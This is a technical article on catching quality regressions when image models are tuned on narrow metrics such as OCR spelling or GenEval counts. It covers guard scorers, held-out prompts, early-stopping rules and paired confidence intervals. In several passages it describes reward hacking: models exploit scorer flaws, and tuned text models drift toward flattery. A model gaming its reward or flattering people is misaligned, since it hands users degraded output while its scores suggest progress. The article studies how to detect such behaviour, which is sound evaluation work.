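# Using a held-out quality check to catch regressions when a generative model is tuned on a narrow metric

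## What is being optimised, and what a held-out quality check adds

Developers often tune a finished generative model on a narrow metric, which is a single automatic score such as whether its code passes a set of tests or whether its images contain the right number of objects. Before the tuned model replaces the old one, they can run a held-out quality check. They give both models prompts not used in the tuning, score the outputs with a different measure of quality, and keep the old model if the new one is worse by more than they are willing to accept.

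### A model that learns to spell

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, set up about as simple a case as one could ask for. Each prompt has the form "A sign that says", followed by some words in quotation marks, and there are 20,000 such prompts for training and 1,000 for testing. The image model draws the sign. A text-reading program (OCR, for optical character recognition) transcribes what is on it, and the score is

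$r = \max(1 - N_e/N_{ref},\ 0)$

where $N_e$ is the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turn the transcription into the requested words, and $N_{ref}$ is the number of characters in those words. A sign that should read FRESH BREAD (11 characters, counting the space) and comes out as FRESH BRED has $N_e = 1$ and scores 10/11, or about 0.91.

In this formula, the picture affects the score only through its transcription, so bad lighting, hands or composition do not lower the score unless they change the transcription. A picture of a shop window in evening light gets the same score as a picture of flat letters on a grey board held in a six-fingered hand, if their transcriptions match.

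The score is not fully reliable even for lettering. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TextPecker*, found that OCR programs and multimodal language models (which also accept images) tend to read malformed letters as the word they most resemble and to skip blurred text. Both errors lower $N_e$ and so inflate the score. *TextAlign* (2026) adds that OCR programs return only a string of characters, which carries no information about deformed letter shapes.

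There is some direct evidence of the cost. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, compared the image model Stable Diffusion 3 with a version tuned on an OCR reward. Text accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.91, while human raters put the tuned model's images below the original's on both aesthetics and quality. (The paper proposes a rival training method, so a poor showing by the usual one suited its argument.)

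### How tuning moves the model

The tuning method here is reinforcement learning, which repeats a short loop. The model draws a group of images for one prompt (24 in the sign experiment), and the narrow metric scores each one. The training program then adjusts the model's weights to make images that scored above the group mean more probable and those below it less probable. The push for each image is its score minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. For example, four images with scores of 1.0, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.4 have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of about 0.24, so the pushes are roughly +0.8, +0.8, 0 and −1.6.

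The update changes the probability of the whole image, not just its spelling. If the correctly spelled signs in these groups tend to have huge letters on an empty background, empty backgrounds also become more probable, and nothing in the training loop counteracts this.

Many qualities that people want from a model have no formula like edit distance. For these, developers train a reward model, a second model that predicts human preferences, usually from pairs of outputs where a person picked the better one. The standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each output $x$ a number $s(x)$ and sets the probability that a person prefers $a$ to $b$ at $1/(1 + e^{-(s(a) - s(b))})$. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained one on about five million votes from Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare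 images without knowing which model made them. A reward model can supply the training signal in the loop above or score the results from outside the loop.

Developers commonly penalise the tuned model for moving away from the original. Training then maximises the reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence of the tuned model's output distribution from the original's, where the developer chooses $\beta$. The divergence is the average of $\log(p_{tuned}/p_{original})$ over the tuned model's own outputs, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the distributions are identical, and about one nat when the tuned model's outputs are typically about 2.7 times as probable under it as under the original. The penalty applies to any change in the distribution, including changes that improve the images.

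### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens with a trained scorer. Early in tuning, high scores correspond to good outputs. Strong optimisation then moves the model towards kinds of output that were rare in the scorer's training data, where the score depends mostly on superficial features. Text models tuned this way drift towards long answers and flattery.

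Reward hacking is the name for raising the trained score by exploiting its flaws instead of improving the outputs. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition, and asked when a substitute score is safe in the sense that raising it can never lower true quality. Their answer is discouraging: if the model may adopt any random mixture of behaviours, the guarantee holds only in the trivial case where one of the two scores is constant. (Restrict the model to a finite set of behaviours and non-trivial safe pairs always exist.)

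Imperfect scores are normal, so it helps to define hacking in a way that allows for them. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) requires only that the substitute score correlate with true quality on the outputs of some base model. Hacking has occurred when optimising the score leaves true quality below the base model's. This definition explains why a metric can look sensible when someone chooses it. Correct spelling may well go with careful drawing in the untuned model's images of signs, but tuning changes the images, and the correlation may not hold in the new ones.

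Overoptimisation is the stretch of tuning in which the trained score still rises while true quality falls. Ban and colleagues saw this when they tuned FLUX.2 [dev], a 32-billion-parameter image model, on their own reward model and, separately, on the public reward model PickScore. Both times, the reward kept rising while image quality levelled off and then declined.

### The parts of the check

The incumbent is the model before tuning. Developers keep a frozen copy of it as a reference and a fallback. A candidate is a tuned version that might replace the incumbent. One tuning run usually yields several candidates, because developers save checkpoints during the run. A regression is a loss of quality in the candidate relative to the incumbent.

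To look for a regression, developers need a guard scorer, which is a quality scorer chosen separately from the narrow metric and kept out of training. They also need held-out prompts, which were not used to train the model or choose its settings. The candidate and incumbent models each generate an output for every prompt, and the guard scorer rates both outputs. The paired difference is the candidate's score minus the incumbent's on the same prompt. Developers average these differences over all the prompts, and may also average them over slices, which are subsets defined in advance, such as portraits or prompts in one language.

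The decision rule comes last, and it depends on a tolerance, which is the largest average loss on the guard scorer that the developers will accept. A lenient rule accepts the candidate if the average difference is no worse than minus the tolerance. A non-inferiority test is stricter because it requires the lower confidence bound on the difference to be above minus the tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is 0.05 and the average difference is −0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.06 to +0.02. The candidate passes the lenient rule because −0.02 is above −0.05, but it fails the non-inferiority test because the lower bound of −0.06 is below −0.05.

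Current practice includes most parts of a held-out quality check. Ban and colleagues kept the untuned model frozen and saved candidate models at five points in each tuning run. A language model then compared each candidate's images with the frozen model's on 1,000 prompts that were not among the 10,000 used for training. A different language model repeated the comparison, and people then judged some of the tuned models in blind votes on Arena.

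### Three separations that "held-out" can mean

People call a check "held-out" when the prompts are new, when the scorer is new, or when nobody could adjust the verdict after seeing the results. A check can have any one of these properties without the others.

A held-out check should use prompts that weren't in the training set. A model tuned on 20,000 sign texts may have learned something specific to those texts, and a score on them would then overstate its gain. Overlap between the training and test prompts can be hard to spot. For a task about arranging objects, Liu and colleagues treated "a photo of A and B" and "a photo of B and A" as one prompt, and removed the reordered copies from training. The check should also include other kinds of prompts, since testing on a thousand unseen sign texts doesn't measure how well the model draws portraits.

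Prompts also stop being held out once somebody uses them to choose between candidates. Ban and colleagues chose the best of five checkpoints using 1,000 prompts, then reported their main results on the same prompts. When scores are noisy, the highest is likely to be partly due to luck. Their final FLUX.2 model, an average of two checkpoints chosen this way, won 66% of comparisons under the language model used for selection and 57% under the second one. On Arena it gained 69 points over the untuned model, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 60% of votes. Luck in selection could explain part of the spread, but so could differences between the judges and the different prompts used by Arena's voters.

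Testing on new prompts does not expose a flaw in the metric itself. A model that has learned to draw malformed letters which OCR transcribes as correct will draw them on unseen signs too, so its spelling score on held-out prompts rises and the exploit looks like a skill that generalises. Only a scorer with different flaws might expose it, and the choice of scorer can decide the verdict. When Ban and colleagues tuned FLUX.2 on their own reward model alone, the candidate won 50.7% of comparisons against the incumbent under one judge and 41.7% under the other. With PickScore as the sole reward, the figures from the same two judges were 46.1% and 51.7%, so they disagreed in the opposite direction.

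A held-out quality check needs a decision rule fixed in advance. Without one, developers can call a small drop noise if they like the candidate and a regression if they don't. Having several scorers makes this worse, because someone could report only the one that improved. If a candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent and four independent guard scorers are each equally likely to go up or down, at least one will go up 15 times out of 16. Real scorers tend to move together, so the true figure is lower. *Personalized Image Generation with Reasoning and Reflection* (2026) uses an aesthetic score to verify that its gains do not come with "obvious image quality regressions". This is a sensible aim, but a decision rule would need a numerical threshold for "obvious".

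### What the scorers take in and return

Most scorers are what *PosterReward* (2026) calls pointwise, meaning they rate one output at a time. Pairwise scorers compare two outputs and pick the better one. The families of scorers in common use differ mainly in the information they receive.

| Family | Takes in | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor | The image alone | One number, roughly 1 to 10 |
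| Preference model | The prompt with an image or a text reply | One number, used to compare outputs for the same prompt |
| Question-answering scorer | The image and yes/no questions drawn from the prompt | The share of "yes" answers, or the probability of "yes" |
| Language-model judge | The prompt, written instructions, and one or two outputs | A rating or a winner |
| Human raters | The prompt and usually two outputs | Votes, which analysts turn into a win rate or an Elo score |

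An aesthetic predictor never receives the prompt, so an attractive image of the wrong subject scores well. Preference models do receive the prompt. One of them, PickScore, was trained on users' choices over more than 500,000 generated images, according to *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026). But one missing object rarely decides a vote on a whole image, and Ban and colleagues found that preference models were largely insensitive to whether an image contained everything in the prompt. They therefore added a question-answering scorer. A language model broke each prompt into about 18 yes/no questions, arranged so that "is the hat red?" counts as failed if there is no hat.

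Narrow questions can distinguish between images that get the same overall rating. In an example from *AlphaGRPO* (2026), a language-model judge gave 0.848 both to an image that matched the prompt "A tree in front partially hides a bench behind it" and to one that did not. This is a single pair, and narrow questions leave anything they don't cover unscored. Judges can also favour whichever output comes first, so careful users show them each pair in both orders.

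The hands in the sign example are a problem for nearly all the automatic families. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) collected 202 pairs of images, one with visible structural faults, such as duplicated limbs, and one without. The aesthetic predictor scored the clean image higher in 84 pairs, fewer than expected by chance. ImageReward, a preference model, did so in 133. The set is small and the researchers were introducing their own scorer, but the set would have to be very unrepresentative for the aesthetic predictor to be good at detecting faults like extra fingers.

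Human raters come closest to measuring what developers care about, but they are slow. Mao and colleagues had 12 experts compare images on 100 prompts for each reward setting, judging aesthetics, match to the prompt and quality separately. Ten such comparisons took 12,000 judgments, which is feasible at the end of a project but hardly feasible at every checkpoint.

### Three views of the check

People disagree about how far to rely on a held-out quality check. On the most favourable view, a separate scorer run on fresh prompts catches the damage that narrow tuning does, and running one is most of what a careful developer needs to do. On a more statistical view, the comparison is useful but counts as evidence only if the candidate passes a preset test, because with too few prompts the average score may hold steady by chance. Sceptics answer that the separate scorer is also imperfect and can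 fail in the same way as the narrow metric, so it is safer to limit the optimisation itself. Much of the disagreement is about facts. If the separate scorer makes the same mistakes as the narrow metric, a pass means little however strict the test. If developers run the check on dozens of candidates and keep whichever passes, the check gradually becomes another target. Some damage, such as a model drawing every portrait in the same style, may not show up in any score that rates one image at a time.

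## The case for an independent scorer on held-out prompts

Tuning pushes a model to exploit flaws in the narrow metric, but not flaws in the guard scorer. A mediocre guard scorer can therefore still be useful, provided its score falls when tuning makes the outputs worse.

The damage also tends to be broad. *GDRO* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model tuned on text accuracy turned a map into a giant banner, and all the map's features disappeared. A scorer doesn't need to be specialized to rate such an image lower. If most damage is like this, almost any sensible scorer should detect it with little overhead and early enough to stop the run.

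### Two tuned models with the same narrow score

The best-known evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who used their method, Flow-GRPO, to tune Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on two narrow metrics that fixed rules can compute. One was the text-accuracy score for signs. The other was GenEval, a benchmark of short prompts such as "a photo of four giraffes". An object detector finds the objects in the image and their colours, and a program compares them with the prompt. For counting prompts, the reward is

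$r = 1 - |N_{gen} - N_{ref}|/N_{ref}$

where $N_{gen}$ is the number of objects the detector finds and $N_{ref}$ is the number requested. Three giraffes instead of four score 0.75. For prompts about colour or position, the model earns part of the reward for the right number of objects and the rest if the colour or position is also right. As with the signs, the rest of the picture does not count unless it confuses the detector.

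The training prompts came from GenEval's own templates, with extra weight on the tasks that the untuned model did badly (seven prompts about position for every one about colour). After reordered duplicates were removed from the training set, tuning raised the overall score on test prompts from 0.63 to 0.95. Results on prompts less like the training set suggest that the model had learned a real skill. On 20 types of object absent from training, the score rose from 0.64 to 0.90. On prompts asking for five or six objects, after training on two to four, it rose from 0.13 to 0.48.

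To find out what the models had lost in achieving the gain, Liu and colleagues generated images with each model from the prompts in DrawBench, a varied set for testing general ability, and rated the images with five scorers. Three of these, the aesthetic predictor, ImageReward and PickScore, are of the kinds described earlier. DeQA uses a multimodal language model to rate how badly low-level faults such as distortion and damaged texture affect an image. UnifiedReward is a more recent preference model, also built on a multimodal language model.

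Each task had two tuning runs, one with a KL penalty ($\beta = 0.04$) and one without. In the table, the task score comes from the task's own test prompts, and the other five columns come from DrawBench.

| Model | Task score | Aesthetic | DeQA | ImageReward | PickScore | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | GenEval 0.63, text 0.59 | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 22.34 | 3.33 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 21.16 | 2.94 |
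| GenEval, with penalty | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 22.37 | 3.51 |
| Text, no penalty | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 21.79 | 3.15 |
| Text, with penalty | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 22.44 | 3.42 |

The two GenEval models are tied on the narrow metric, so a developer with only that number would have no reason to prefer either. On DrawBench they are far apart. Without the penalty DeQA fell by 1.30, over twenty times the fall with it, and ImageReward roughly halved. In the text task the narrow metric slightly favours the wrong model, since the run without the penalty scored 0.93 against 0.92 and came out worse on all five guard scorers. This is about as clear a demonstration as the favourable view could want. (A third run, with PickScore itself as the reward, is less informative here because that reward overlaps with the guard scorers.)

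Comparing models at the same narrow score matters because damage tends to grow as tuning continues. A model that stopped at 0.80 might look less damaged than one at 0.95 simply because it had changed less. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) therefore compares its tuned models only once they reach a common GenEval or text score.

The models tuned with the penalty are harder to judge. All three preference scores rose in both tasks, but the aesthetic score fell from 5.39 to 5.25 for GenEval and to 5.32 for text, and DeQA fell by 0.06 and 0.01 respectively. Liu and colleagues describe the image quality metrics in the GenEval run as "essentially unchanged". They may well be right, but they report means without confidence intervals, so a reader can't tell whether a fall of 0.14 is noise. They also don't set a tolerance for declines. With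 a tolerance of 0.10 on the aesthetic score, a lenient rule would reject the GenEval candidate and accept the text one.

An average can also hide damage that affects only some prompts. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reward hacking still occurs for certain prompts even with the penalty, and a few bad images would barely change the benchmark mean.

### Whether people see the same damage

A drop in five automatic scores would matter less if people looking at the images didn't mind. Wang and colleagues partly checked this. They applied Flow-GRPO to another image model, FLUX.1-dev, and measured text accuracy on 1,024 test prompts. UnifiedReward scored the same images from 1 to 5 separately for match to the prompt, coherence and style. Twenty-one people also picked the best image in each of 20 sets of four. Each set had one image from the untuned model, one from each of two Flow-GRPO checkpoints,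 and one from the method Wang and colleagues proposed.

| Model | Text accuracy | Prompt match | Coherence | Style | Votes for best quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.58 | 3.26 | 3.76 | 3.26 | 33% |
| Flow-GRPO, step 160 | 0.87 | 3.29 | 3.73 | 3.18 | 18% |
| Flow-GRPO, step 400 | 0.95 | 3.12 | 3.71 | 3.05 | 8% |

The rival method received 34% of the quality votes, and the other 7% were ties. By step 400 the images had got worse by both the guard scores and the votes. When asked which image had the most accurate text, voters called it a tie among the tuned models 83% of the time, although the OCR program had scored one checkpoint at 0.87 and another at 0.95. The last stretch of tuning raised the narrow score by 0.08, but people noticed little change other than the drop in image quality.

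The results at step 160 give less support to the favourable view. The untuned model already had nearly twice as many quality votes as the checkpoint, but prompt match had risen by 0.03, while coherence had fallen by 0.03 and style by 0.08. A developer with a tolerance of 0.10 on each mark would have accepted a checkpoint that people liked much less than the untuned model. The study is small, and 420 votes on 20 sets of images are far from 420 independent observations. Still, two of the guard scorer's three marks correctly fell, though they gave little indication of how strongly people would prefer the untuned model.

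Wang and colleagues also combined the narrow metric and the guard scorer into a single "corrected score", $r(\hat{u} - 3) + 0.2$, where $r$ is text accuracy and $\hat{u}$ is the average of the three UnifiedReward marks. It rose from 0.449 for the untuned model to 0.548 at step 160, then fell to 0.481 at step 400, so it does reflect the later damage. But between the untuned model and step 160, $\hat{u}$ fell from 3.43 to 3.40, and the gain in text accuracy outweighed the fall. In a combined score, a large gain on the narrow metric can offset a loss of quality, which a separate tolerance on the guard scorer is meant to prevent.

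Their GenEval results show why the choice of prompts matters as well as the choice of scorer. As Flow-GRPO raised the GenEval score from 0.62 to 0.89, coherence and style fell, and the images came to look almost like flat drawings. The prompt-match score still rose throughout, from 3.30 to 3.45. Wang and colleagues explain that GenEval prompts list only objects and their attributes, so an image can lose all its detail and still match the prompt perfectly. On those prompts, a prompt-match scorer largely duplicates the narrow metric. It might have caught the loss on prompts that describe a scene, which is a good reason to follow Liu and colleagues in running the guard scorers on a separate benchmark.

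### Watching the scores while training runs

Developers can run a guard scorer on saved checkpoints throughout training, and the trend may be more informative than a single comparison at the end. Hong and colleagues did this with Janus-Pro, an image model that, unlike Stable Diffusion, generates an image piece by piece, as a language model generates text. They trained it for about 3,000 steps on one reward at a time and tracked eight scorers. When the reward came from an object detector, or from a model that judges whether the image matches the prompt, that reward climbed steadily while human-preference, aesthetic and DeQA scores declined. When the reward was HPS, a preference model, the aesthetic score also rose, but measures of correct content dropped. In each case, the decline appeared in a scorer of a different kind from the reward.

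In the researchers' own test of 202 image pairs, DeQA preferred the image without structural faults only 104 times, which is close to chance. The drop in its score presumably had another cause, such as poorer texture. This fits the idea that a guard scorer can miss one kind of fault and still catch a regression, because narrow tuning usually causes several kinds at once. DeQA would be little help, though, against a candidate whose only fault was extra limbs.

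In the same paper, however, the Janus-Pro model trained on the object detector scored higher than the untuned model on WISE, a separate benchmark with its own marks for realism (0.41 against 0.36) and aesthetics (0.44 against 0.38). The tuning may have improved the model in some respects, since the untuned model was small and scored poorly to begin with. Either way, a developer who had chosen WISE as the held-out check would have seen no regression.

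Scoring images takes much less compute than training. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) ran an aesthetic predictor and ImageReward on images during training and called the extra computation negligible. It used the two scores to decide which images should receive a KL penalty, so neither could still serve as a guard scorer for the resulting model. Developers can score images that the training loop has already produced, but a check on held-out prompts also requires generating new images, which takes more compute than scoring them.

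Stopping early can easily save more compute than the held-out check uses. In Wang and colleagues' text experiment, Flow-GRPO used about 60 GPU hours to reach step 160 and 149 to reach step 400. The last 89 hours, or 60% of the total, produced a text score that people could hardly distinguish from the earlier one and images that they liked less.

### A rule for stopping

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simple automatic rule for when a falling score should stop a run, intended for computing platforms where many customers tune language models on shared hardware. Each run has a quality check at regular intervals. If the score falls at two checks in a row, the program stops the run, keeps the checkpoint with the best score and frees the hardware.

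Suppose the scores are 0.60, 0.66, 0.70, 0.68 and 0.65. The program stops after the fifth check and keeps the third checkpoint. Waiting for a second consecutive fall avoids stopping a healthy run because of one unlucky score. However, the rule only checks whether each score is lower than the one before, not by how much. A run that scores 0.70, 0.66, 0.67, 0.62, 0.63, 0.58 never triggers it, even though quality is clearly falling.

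Zhang and colleagues tested the rule in a simulation of 200 jobs, repeated with five random seeds. In the main test, 80% of the jobs involved tuning a language model on a reward model. Of these runs, 60% were damaged, meaning the quality score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell by 0.10 to 0.30. In the other 40%, quality rose to the end, apart from noise. The rule had access to the noisy scores but not to the labels.

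They compared it with two alternatives. A loss-plateau rule stops a run when the training loss, the quantity that training minimises, has almost stopped improving. A fixed rule stops every reward-model run 65% of the way through. Precision is the share of stopped runs that were damaged, recall is the share of damaged runs that the rule stopped, and the false-positive rate is the share of undamaged runs that it stopped.

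| Rule | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two consecutive falls in quality | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Loss plateau | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Always stop at 65% | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |

The loss-plateau rule performs poorly because the loss flattens at about the same point in damaged and healthy runs. Only the separate quality score distinguishes them, so the case for having one is very strong within the simulation.

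Zhang and colleagues present 1.5% as the two-falls rule's false-positive rate among healthy reward-model runs, but on that definition the rule that stops all such runs would have a rate of 100%, not the reported 64.5%. The 64.5% makes sense if the denominator also includes the simpler tuning jobs that made up the other fifth of the workload, whose scores never decline. Among healthy reward-model runs alone, the two-falls rule's rate would then be a little over 2%, which is still low.

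The rule's performance depends on how noisy the checks are. With a standard deviation of 0.01 in the quality score, the rule made no mistakes. At 0.05, which Zhang and colleagues regard as the top of the realistic range, precision was 91.3% and recall was 88.9%. At 0.12, where the noise is larger than some of the drops the rule has to detect, precision was 81.1% and recall was 69.6%. Precision also depends on how common damage is, and dropped to 89.1% when only a fifth of the reward-model runs were damaged.

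The interval between checks matters even more for the savings. Checking after every 5% of training saved 24.1% of the planned computation, against 9.9% for every 15% and 0.7% for every 30%. In a run that peaks at 65%, for example, the two falls come at 70% and 75% with checks every 5%, but at 75% and 90% with checks every 15%, when the run is nearly over. With checks every 30%, only the one at 90% comes between the peak and the end, so there is no time for a second fall. Frequent checks probably reduce accuracy, because quality changes less between neighbouring checks and noise can more easily reverse their order. Zhang and colleagues report no error rates for this comparison.

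### What the simulation assumes

The 99.3% measures how well the rule detects a decline in a noisy series, not the chance that a guard scorer will catch reward hacking. The simulation defines a damaged run as one whose quality score falls, and the rule monitors that same score with random noise added. The simulation therefore assumes that the score falls whenever the outputs get worse, so it provides no evidence about how often this happens with a real guard scorer.

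That second question could easily matter more. If a guard scorer kept rising in 40% of damaged runs, recall would fall to about 60%, however well the rule handled noise. In Wang and colleagues' GenEval experiment, the prompt-match score was higher at each reported checkpoint even as the images lost detail. A rule that waits for two falls in that score might never have stopped the run.

Zhang and colleagues call replaying the rule on records of real training runs "the primary missing validation". They also note that their noise is independent from one check to the next, and that correlated noise would probably cause more false alarms. Until someone does the replay, EvalStop is good evidence that a simple rule suffices when the guard scorer is sound, but evidence that guard scorers are often sound has to come from experiments on real models.

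### Reporting scorers that played no part in training

Some version of this check is now common in research on tuning image models. *PRECISE* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a new way of adding randomness when the model generates images during training. It tunes Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore, HPSv2.1 (a version of HPS) and CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. Its results tables list these three as "training rewards" and ImageReward, UnifiedReward and an aesthetic score as "held-out metrics". It also keeps 2,048 captions out of training for evaluation. *FewStepRL* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) plots held-out benchmark scores against training iterations and finds that some of its faster methods often came with larger losses on held-out measures.

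In Zou and colleagues' main experiment, their method came first of four on all three training rewards. On the held-out scorers, it came first on one and second on the other two, behind a different rival each time. This is still a good result, but a reader who saw only the training rewards would think the lead was more consistent than it is.

However, a developer needs more than these tables before replacing a model. Zou and colleagues give no scores for the untuned model, so a reader cannot tell whether any tuned model regressed from it. They also used no human raters. They report a spread for most scores, such as 1.615 ± 0.004 for ImageReward, but it only measures how much the score varies when the images are generated with three random seeds. They trained each version only once, so the spread does not include how much the score would vary if they repeated the training.

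## Comparing two models prompt by prompt

Suppose a developer runs the check on 400 held-out prompts. Each model generates one image per prompt, and a guard scorer rates each image out of 100. The incumbent averages 71.3 and the candidate 70.4. On the second view of the check, this drop of 0.9 means little until the developer knows how large a drop chance alone could produce, because another 400 prompts, or new images for the same prompts, would have produced different averages.

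Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to statistics for language-model tests, treats the prompts as a random sample from a much larger population of possible prompts. The average difference on the 400 prompts is only an estimate of the average difference over that population, which is the one that matters.

Write $A$ for the candidate's score on a prompt and $B$ for the incumbent's. The paired difference on prompt $i$ is $d_i = A_i - B_i$, and the estimate is the mean $\bar d$ over $n$ prompts. Its standard error, the typical distance between such an estimate and the true value, is

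$SE = s_d/\sqrt{n}$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences. The 95% confidence interval is $\bar d \pm 1.96 \times SE$. If the developer repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of these intervals would contain the true average difference.

### Why pairing narrows the interval

Some prompts are hard for every model. A crowded street scene will probably score low for both the incumbent and the candidate, and a single apple on a table will score high for both. Subtracting one score from the other removes this shared part. Expanding the square in the definition of variance gives

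$Var(A-B) = Var(A) + Var(B) - 2\,Cov(A,B)$

where the covariance is the correlation between the two models' scores multiplied by both standard deviations.

Suppose each model's scores have a standard deviation of 12, so a variance of 144, and the correlation between the two models' scores is 0.8. An analyst who ignores the pairing adds the variances to get 288, divides by the 400 prompts and takes the square root, which gives a standard error of 0.85. The interval runs from −2.56 to 0.76, which is compatible with no regression. An analyst who uses the pairing subtracts twice the covariance (2 × 0.8 × 144 = 230.4) from 288 to get 57.6. The standard error is then 0.38 and the interval runs from −1.64 to −0.16, so the candidate is probably worse.

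Both analysts have the same images and scores. The first calculation would be right if each model had received a separate set of 400 prompts. Each model would then need 2,000 prompts to reach a standard error of 0.38.

When the two standard deviations are equal, pairing multiplies the variance by one minus the correlation. Miller reports that pairing cuts the variance by a third for two models with a correlation of 0.5, but his figures (two variances of 1/12 and a covariance of 1/24) give a cut of one half. The error carries over into his sample-size example, where 969 questions should be about 727, but it doesn't affect his advice.

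Comparing prompt by prompt helps more when the two models' scores are strongly correlated, and heavy tuning may well weaken that correlation. With a correlation of 0.4, the interval in the 400-prompt example would run from −2.19 to 0.39. That range includes zero, so the same fall of 0.9 could no longer be distinguished from no change.

### Several images per prompt

A generative model gives a different output each time it runs, so a score on one image is partly luck. Miller splits each score into the model's average for that prompt and a random remainder. The variance likewise splits into variance between prompts and variance within prompts, which Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls data noise and prediction noise.

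Suppose that 124 of each model's 144 comes from differences between prompts, and 20 from differences between images for the same prompt. Pairing leaves 124 + 124 − 230.4 = 17.6 of the first part, because the candidate has lost more on some prompts than on others. If the two models draw their images independently, pairing removes none of the second part, and 20 + 20 = 40 remains. With $K$ images per prompt from each model, the squared standard error is

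$SE^2 = (17.6 + 40/K)/n$

| Prompts | Images per prompt | Images per model | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 0.38 |
| 400 | 4 | 1,600 | 0.26 |
| 400 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.21 |
| 1,600 | 1 | 1,600 | 0.19 |

Adding prompts reduces both parts of the variance, while adding images per prompt reduces only one. For a fixed number of images, it is therefore best to generate one per prompt. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same result for language-model responses. The derivation assumes that more independent prompts are available without extra effort or expense.

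*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compared repeating questions with adding new ones on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan that used the budget on new questions first. But a plan that only added questions stopped improving once it had used them all.

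Extra samples are therefore most useful on a fixed benchmark, or on a slice for which the developer has only 30 prompts. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang finds that two typical language models must differ by 11 percentage points to reach significance at the 5% level if the comparison uses neither pairing nor averaging samples. Either method alone lowers the threshold to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

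Wang finds that within-prompt noise is usually the larger part in paired comparisons, whereas on MMLU the differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance. These results are compatible, because the MMLU figure describes a model's score by itself. Pairing removes most of the variation in difficulty, so within-prompt noise makes up more of what is left. (All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the balance for an aesthetic score could be different.)

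The analyst has to average the image scores for each prompt before computing the standard error. Treating four images for each of 400 prompts as 1,600 separate observations would give a standard error of 0.19 in the example instead of the correct 0.26. Miller also warns against lowering a language model's sampling temperature, which controls how random its output is, just to get steadier scores. This changes the model being tested and can increase the variance between prompts, which triples in one of his examples.

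### Sharing the starting noise

Diffusion models, the most common kind of image model, turn random noise into a picture over many steps. If the incumbent and the candidate start from the same noise on the same prompt, their pictures often share a layout, and noise that leads to a good picture from one model tends to do so from the other. The within-prompt parts of the two scores are then correlated too. If that correlation is 0.5 in the example, the variance of the paired difference falls from 57.6 to 37.6 and the standard error from 0.38 to 0.31, without generating any more pictures. *FlowCred* (2026) proves, for videos, that matching random seeds reduces the variance by twice the covariance divided by the number of seeds. Matching seeds would therefore increase the variance if the covariance were negative.

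*Images Talk Back* (2026) uses this design on GenEval's 553 prompts, with six seeds per prompt and the same initial noise for every method.

Some samplers also inject fresh noise at each step. *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization* (2026) found that two models trained on only 500 images each produced highly similar pictures when they shared the injected noise, and pictures with no similarity when they did not. With such a sampler, matching only the starting noise may do little to make two models' pictures similar.

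A shared seed doesn't guarantee the same noise floor, or even the same image, on different hardware. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) tested six image models and found that generating images in batches changed nearly every output, even with the same prompt and seed. Reduced numerical precision often made the change larger, and switching to another graphics processor could change every image. If the developer generated the incumbent's images last month on different hardware, part of the paired difference may come from the hardware, so it is safer to generate both sets together.

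### Comparing the incumbent with itself

Running the incumbent twice with different seeds and comparing the two runs is a simple test of the whole procedure. The true difference is zero, so any gap shows how much the result moves when the model hasn't changed, which is called the noise floor. In the example, 95% of such gaps would lie within about 0.62 of zero. A gap of 2 would suggest a fault in the procedure, such as a changed image size or a different version of the scorer.

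*DecoyCount* (2026), a test of how well models count, measured its noise floor before making comparisons. It ran every model three times under each condition and found a pooled standard deviation of 0.70 percentage points. Two single runs had to differ by 1.93 points to count as different, which is $1.96 \times \sqrt{2}$ times the standard deviation, since both runs are noisy. The spread for individual models and conditions ranged from 0.19 to 2.47 points, so a floor borrowed from another model could be badly wrong, although an estimate from three runs is very rough.

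*SPRING-5* (2026), which studies how rewriting a tool's documentation affects AI agents, now recommends measuring the noise floor directly. It first estimated the floor from existing runs in which a method had left the documentation untouched. That estimate required no extra runs, but it covered only the tools whose documentation no method had edited, and it made the noise seem to depend strongly on the particular model.

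Reruns on the same prompts don't measure how much the result depends on which prompts the developer chose. For this reason, Wang criticises benchmarks that use the spread between reruns as their only error bar. A regression can exceed the noise floor and still be specific to these 400 prompts.

### Related prompts

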